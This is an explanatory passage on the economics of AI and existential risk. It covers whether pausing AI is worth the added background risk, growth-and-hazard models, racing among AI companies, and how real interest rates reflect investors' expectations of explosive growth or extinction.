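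Whether to pause AI depends on how dangerous the world is without it. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year pause adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of extinction, so it has to lower the risk from AI by more than that. Growiec and Prettner think the risk from other causes is much lower. They estimate that humanity could expect to survive natural dangers alone for hundreds of thousands of years or more, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps ten to a hundred. If humanity could otherwise expect to last 10,000 years, a ten-year pause would add only 0.1 percentage points. Pausing only AI would also add less risk than halting all progress, since work on vaccines and other protection could continue.

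Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the planner chooses well. Growiec and Prettner's AI with fixed goals never responds to the rising hazard, so growth makes things steadily worse. Human governments might fail to respond too. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early draft, argued that countries might keep building dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they became. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes a similar problem among companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and the danger from the winner's AI rises. If the market is large enough, companies race even though each can expect to be worse off if it wins.

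Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result that growth lowers extinction risk, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also stress that their argument supports strict regulation of dangerous technology, because growth lowers the risk mainly by leading people to demand safety sooner.

### Interest rates as evidence

Nobody knows the true hazard or growth rate, but people who save and borrow act on their guesses about both. Cowen remarked that a higher risk of extinction should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish worked out the argument for AI in 2023 and pointed out that explosive growth should raise them too.

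People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people want to save and more want to borrow, lenders can charge more. In the standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + extinction hazard + risk aversion × growth in consumption.

With an impatience of 1 percent, a risk aversion of 1 and growth of 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. If people expect 30 percent growth instead, the rate is 31 percent. If they expect 2 percent growth and an extinction hazard of 5 percent a year, it is 8 percent.

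Chow and his colleagues compared countries using inflation-protected bonds and surveys of expected inflation, and found that long-term real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. Because long-term rates were low in early 2023, they inferred that investors did not expect either kind of superintelligence within about 30 years.

Long-term interest rates are strong evidence only against the claim that investors are nearly certain of explosive growth or extinction. Suppose a bond pays $100 in 30 years and nothing before. With ordinary growth and the figures above, it is worth about $41 today, a yield of 3 percent. If investors see a 10 percent chance that growth will jump to 30 percent a year after 20 years, the bond's price falls to about $37, and the yield rises only to 3.3 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years would have almost the same effect. Many other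 things move long-term rates by a third of a percentage point, so an observer can't tell a 10 percent chance from none by looking at rates. A 50 percent chance of the growth explosion would raise the yield to about 5.1 percent, which would be much easier to detect.

The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on who gets richer. A worker who expects AI to halve her income within ten years has good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. If most people expect wages to fall while a few owners of capital get the gains, rates could rise much less than the formula implies, even if average growth is explosive. People afraid of being left without capital would also save more, but they might sell bonds to buy shares in AI companies, which would push bond yields up.

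Expecting extinction is also hard to act on. A person who is sure the world will end in ten years could gain by borrowing heavily and never repaying, but banks lend against income and property, so he could not borrow enough to affect interest rates. A large investor could bet that rates will rise, but would profit only if other investors came to agree while there was still time to spend the money.

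Even a clear rise in interest rates would be ambiguous, because government borrowing raises them, and so does borrowing by companies to build data centres, whether or not the AI in them ever becomes a superintelligence. Share prices would also be ambiguous, because a boom would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.
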